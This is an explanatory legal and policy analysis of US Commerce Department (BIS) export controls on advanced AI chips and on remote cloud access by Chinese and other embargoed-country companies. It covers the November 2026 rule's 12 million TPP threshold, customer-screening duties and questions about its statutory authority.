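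BIS has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. A year later it also required a license for chips going to other countries if they were "for an entity" with its headquarters in China or Macau. BIS did not state whether a chip in Malaysia was "for" a Chinese company that only rented time on it, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). BIS later corrected its 2023 rules but still did not discuss further controls on cloud access, as Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Corrections Rule* pointed out.

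Many companies took the silence as permission. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips, partly because data centers there sold computing time to Chinese customers. Smuggling probably also played a part, according to National Law Review.

The AI Diffusion Rule of 15 January 2025 would have controlled the spread of chips much more broadly. It required licenses for advanced chips worldwide, sorted countries into tiers, and controlled the weights of some AI models. Export controls measure a chip's computing power in total processing performance (TPP). A customer could still buy up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a license, which the White House described as about 1,700 advanced chips. Exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of the rule and until January 2026 for the rest, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New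 License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*.

Companies never had to comply with the rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before the main deadline, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, tell its enforcement staff to ignore it, and issue a replacement "in the future", as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reported. Industry and allied governments had protested against the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS did not formally rescind the rule for another 18 months, and during that time companies could not be sure which parts still reflected BIS's view of the law.

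### Two other attempts in 2026

In January 2026, BIS set conditions for selling some advanced chips to China. The rule, published in the Federal Register, requires the recipient to use "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. Licensed Chinese buyers therefore had to screen their remote users ten months before BIS set similar expectations for data centers elsewhere.

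On 26 February, BIS sent OIRA a draft called "AI Action Plan Implementation", named after the White House's July 2025 AI plan. BIS withdrew the draft in March and never published it, so it had no legal effect.

A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would have let BIS restrict foreign adversaries' remote access to technologies, including AI chips, through cloud services. BIS supported the bill, which had some bipartisan backing but did not become law, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

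### What needs a license now

In November BIS acted without the new law. Its press release described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council (BIS, 2026). Agencies do not usually describe their own regulations that way, and WilmerHale takes the wording as a sign that officials disagreed about whether to issue the rule. BIS issued it as an interim final rule, so it took effect on publication.

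The main provision is an end-use control, a license requirement that depends on what the buyer will do with the goods. A seller needs a license to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data center if the seller knows that the data center gives or will give certain companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP scores of all the chips involved.

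The companies covered are those with headquarters, or an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. China is by far the most important of these countries, and the others include Russia, Iran and North Korea. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 embargoed countries, while National Law Review gives 22. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore is covered, but a German company's office in Shanghai apparently is not.

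BIS closed several obvious ways around the requirement:

- A foreign manufacturer cannot escape it by building American chips into its own servers. American controls often ignore a small share of American parts in a foreign product, but BIS removed that allowance here.
- A data center cannot avoid it by waiting until after delivery to take on a Chinese customer. BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs its own license, even if the chips stay where they are and the data center had no part in importing them.
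- A provider cannot simply split the chips among several sites. BIS adds up "linked data centers", which share resources, balance workloads and copy data between them, even if the link is only digital.

BIS will review these license applications case by case, whereas it normally applies a presumption of denial to direct sales of the same chips to companies from these countries.

BIS made one exception, for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content. A Chinese online retailer can rent any number of chips abroad to suggest products to shoppers, as long as the chip supplier reports the customer, the computing power and the checks it carried out to BIS. If the retailer also used the chips to write product descriptions, it would lose the exception, because the system must not generate new content.

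### Twelve million TPP in chips and years

TPP is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the number of bits in each value. An Nvidia H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit values, so its TPP is 15,832. National Law Review calculated how much hardware crosses the threshold.

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
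| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

A group of 758 H100s needs 95 standard eight-chip servers. Each server draws about 10 kilowatts, so the group draws roughly one megawatt, not counting cooling. In its May 2025 guidance, BIS had told exporters to be careful about data centers above 10 megawatts.

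The threshold is much lower than those in the 2024 proposals. A cluster at the threshold has a peak speed of 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second (12 million TPP divided by 16 bits). At that speed, a training run of 10^26 operations would take about four years and three months. At a third of the peak speed, which is more realistic, it would take almost 13 years. The interim cluster threshold in Biden's order, 10^20 operations per second, is about 133 times higher.

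A Chinese developer would need about 30,000 H100s, or 475 million TPP, to finish a training run of 10^26 operations in 116 days. That is 40 times the new threshold, so BIS could have set the threshold much higher and still caught the largest training runs. A customer just at the threshold could do about 2 × 10^24 operations in three months at a third of peak speed, which is a fiftieth of the 2024 reporting threshold for training runs.

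However, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes a wider target, computing power for "training or running" advanced models. Running a finished model for users takes far fewer chips than training a frontier model. A low number also makes it harder to assemble large amounts of computing power from many small contracts with unconnected providers. A developer seeking 30,000 H100s in lots of 757 would need 40 contracts, and dividing one training run among 40 unconnected sites would be very difficult.

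The new threshold is less than half the yearly allowance in the Diffusion Rule, but that allowance counted chips that a customer bought, whereas BIS now counts the computing power that Chinese and other listed companies can use. A foreign data center with 100,000 chips therefore needs no license under this provision if, for example, it rents them only to Japanese customers.

BIS left unclear whether a provider must add together the computing power it rents to unrelated Chinese companies. If one rents 700 H100s from a provider in Japan and another rents 100, neither crosses the threshold alone, but together they have 12.7 million TPP. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) finds no clear answer. BIS wrote of access for "companies", in the plural, which suggests that the provider must combine them. Katten advises data centers to track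 each customer group separately, which would mean not combining them.

### Checking the customer's customers

BIS expects a chip seller to get information from the foreign data center about how it checks its customers, and to be able to give that information to BIS. The checks must establish whether anyone in a listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. According to National Law Review, BIS wants this so that companies cannot avoid the rule through "corporate restructurings or spinoffs".

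If the data center refuses to answer or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use. The seller must then resolve the doubt or apply for a license before shipping, so not knowing no longer helps the seller as it usually would. Under the cloud proposal, by contrast, the government would have had to infer knowledge from a provider's conduct.

The checks also go beyond the data center's own customers. BIS wrote that a license may be necessary if a customer from an unlisted country uses the computing power to train a model for a Chinese company, takes part in training one, or provides models to such a company. Read literally, the last condition could cover a French developer that rents 1,000 H100s in Norway and sells access to its model to one Chinese manufacturer. BIS may not have intended that result, but a cautious data center would now ask the developer about its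 sales.

The following case shows how the rules work together. A Japanese cloud provider orders 5,000 H100s from an American server maker, and a Singapore company with a Chinese parent wants to rent 1,000 of them.

| Step | Who acts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Order | The server maker asks how the provider checks its customers | The provider describes its checks and names the Chinese parent |
| Calculation | The server maker multiplies 1,000 chips by 15,832 | 15.8 million TPP, above the threshold |
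| License | The server maker applies to BIS | BIS decides case by case; without a license, the sale cannot go ahead on these terms |
| Alternative 1 | The provider refuses to discuss its customers | BIS presumes that the server maker knows of a prohibited use |
| Alternative 2 | The Singapore company appears a year after delivery | The provider itself must get a license before renting it the chips |

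In the second alternative, the Japanese provider cannot claim it didn't know about the American rule, because sellers that ship without a license must notify recipients that a license will be required if they later supply listed companies above the threshold, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

Providers will have the most trouble screening customers who lie. Renting hundreds of expensive chips under a false name is harder than renting one server that way, but many data centers sell through brokers, and a provider may have no contractual right to ask who a broker's customers are. Katten recommends writing audit, suspension and termination rights into new contracts.

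### Data centers that already serve Chinese companies

A data center that already provides a "significant volume" of computing power to listed companies must obtain a license within 90 days (by 17 February 2027) to continue, or "face future export restrictions". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points out that an application is not enough. A data center could therefore miss the deadline because BIS was slow to decide.

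BIS also did not define "significant volume", although it probably meant the same 12 million TPP. WilmerHale found the more basic problem that BIS did not identify the prohibition such a license would lift. The main provision applies when someone exports or transfers chips. A data center that bought its chips in 2024 and has served the same Chinese customer ever since has not exported or transferred any chips since the rule took effect.

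The threat of future restrictions may be enough to make a data center operator end an old contract, whether or not a court would agree that continuing it broke the law. Operators need new chips every few years, and nearly all the best ones depend on American technology. BIS could refuse to license an operator's next order.

The exception appears to let operators that serve recommender systems carry on, but BIS wrote in the preamble that they may continue for 90 days and then need a license. Katten advises anyone relying on the exception to confirm first that it is available.

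### Five more countries

BIS also now requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them, because it considers the risk of diversion there too high.

Recipients with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter sends BIS monthly reports with details of the products. An American cloud company can therefore still equip a data center in Malaysia without this license, while a Malaysian competitor has to wait for BIS to grant one. The exemption does not cover the 12 million TPP control, so the chips still need a license if the American company knows that the Malaysian site will serve a Chinese company above the threshold.

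The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list. BIS also threatened import restrictions and tighter export controls against governments that tolerate evasion, which gives those governments a reason to police their own data centers.

Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also reports a new requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies. The other law firms do not mention it, and BIS's summary lists only the five. The discrepancy probably arises because the rule also restored older license requirements for a wider group of countries, which Morrison Foerster describes.

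### Whether BIS had the authority

BIS relies on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it control exports, reexports and transfers of goods, software and technology. Renting out computing time is a service, and the customer never receives the chip. BIS used to advise that a company providing computing power "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", which put the service outside the export rules.

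BIS's support for the Remote Access Security Act further complicates its position. If the 2018 Act already allowed controls on remote access, BIS had little need for a new law. WilmerHale infers that BIS thought it needed one, and doubts that BIS has the authority for every part of the rule. BIS could reply that agencies often ask Congress to confirm a power without conceding that they lack it.

The dispute affects some parts of the rule more than others. BIS has strong grounds to regulate chip sales. It has long required licenses for ordinary goods headed for a forbidden use, such as a weapons program, and a sale to a data center that will serve Chinese companies fits the same pattern. In that case BIS is regulating the chip, and the old guidance about services does not prevent this.

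BIS's case is weaker when a data center that already owns the chips takes on a new customer. BIS calls this a transfer within a country, which its regulations define as a change of end use or end user. A critic would answer that the data center still uses the chips to sell computing time, and that only the buyer has changed. The case for the 90-day demand on existing arrangements is weaker still, because those arrangements may not have changed.

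BIS also claims that part of this was already illegal. It now reads its October 2023 rule as covering data center chips if a listed company buys them or is their "exclusive or primary" remote user, with more than 50 percent of the computing power. It encourages companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past deployments contestable, and National Law Review describes the reading as retroactive.

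Two examples show why the older requirement still matters:

- A data center abroad has 1,000 H100s and rents 600 to a Chinese company. That is 9.5 million TPP, below the new threshold, but 60 percent of the total. BIS would say that the chips needed a license under the 2023 rule.
- A data center abroad has 20,000 H100s and rents 2,000 to a Chinese company. That is only 10 percent of the total, but 31.7 million TPP, so only the new control applies.

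The reading is plausible for a data center that someone built to serve one Chinese customer, since its chips were "for" that customer in any ordinary sense. Holding companies liable under it would be harder, because BIS had published advice that computing services were outside its rules and had let the trade grow openly for three years. A court would probably be reluctant to punish an exporter who had relied on that advice.

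The courts may never decide the question. The 2018 Act exempts BIS's decisions from most of the usual court review, so a challenger would have to show that BIS exceeded its statutory powers or violated the Constitution. Large chip sellers also depend on BIS for other licenses, so they have reason not to sue. The simplest fix would be for the Congress that meets in January 2027 to pass a version of the Remote Access Security Act.

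Companies can object in writing before then. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) gives the comment deadline as 18 January 2027, while Morrison Foerster gives 19 January. The later date is probably right, because sixty days from publication is 18 January, a federal holiday. The rule stays in force while BIS reads the comments.

### Compared with the cloud proposal

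| | Cloud proposal of January 2024 | Export rule of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Never in force | In force since 19 November 2026 |
| Statute | IEEPA | Export Control Reform Act |
| Who checks | American cloud providers check customers and supervise foreign resellers | Chip sellers check foreign data centers, which check their customers |
| Customers of concern | All foreign customers | Companies from China, Macau and other embargoed countries |
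| Location of the machines | In the United States, or abroad if an American provider runs them | Outside the United States |
| Size that matters | Any account for identity checks; the 10^26 threshold for AI reports | More than 12 million TPP |
| Training runs | The provider reports them to Commerce | No report |
| Power to refuse | Only special measures against hacking | BIS can deny a license |

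BIS adopted a test close to the one parts of the industry had requested in 2024. It is based on the amount of computing and on export-controlled chips, and it covers only customers from countries of concern. But the U.S. Chamber of Commerce had proposed the test for reporting very large training runs, while BIS required a license at a far lower level of computing power.

The change of statute also shifted much of the work of checking customers to foreign data centers. The cloud proposal would not have required checks by foreign competitors, but the November rule applies to them because they need American chips. A Chinese company that an American provider turns away in Japan will face the same restriction at a Japanese provider.

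The November rule also largely avoids the Stored Communications Act, the main legal obstacle to the AI training reports, because a foreign data center mostly gives information to a chip seller rather than to the government. European privacy law may still cause difficulty, since a data center in Germany, for example, would be telling an American supplier who owns its customers.

The two schemes cover very different situations. The table takes four customers and asks what would happen to each.

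| Customer | Under the cloud proposal | Under the November rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese developer renting 30,000 H100s from a Japanese company in Japan | Nothing, unless the Japanese company resells American capacity | License needed |
| Chinese developer renting 30,000 H100s from an American company in Virginia | Identity check, and a report if the run is large enough | Nothing |
| French developer training a 2 × 10^26 model in Virginia | Identity check, and a report if the cluster is large enough | Nothing |
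| Foreign hacker renting one server from an American company | Identity check | Nothing |

A chip that stays in the United States has not been exported, so the rule does not cover it, as National Law Review points out. Unless some other restriction applies, such as sanctions against the particular company, a Chinese developer can apparently rent chips in Virginia that BIS may refuse to let it rent in Japan. The cloud proposal would not have stopped that rental either, but Commerce would have known about it.

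The November rule will give BIS some information about foreign training. A license application should show who wants the computing power and how much, and the reports on recommender systems and the five countries will show where some of the chips go. But BIS did not ask anyone to estimate the number of operations in a training run, give its dates or describe how the developer protects the finished model. It will receive no application for a large model that a French or Indian company trains for its own market, whether in Virginia or Japan.
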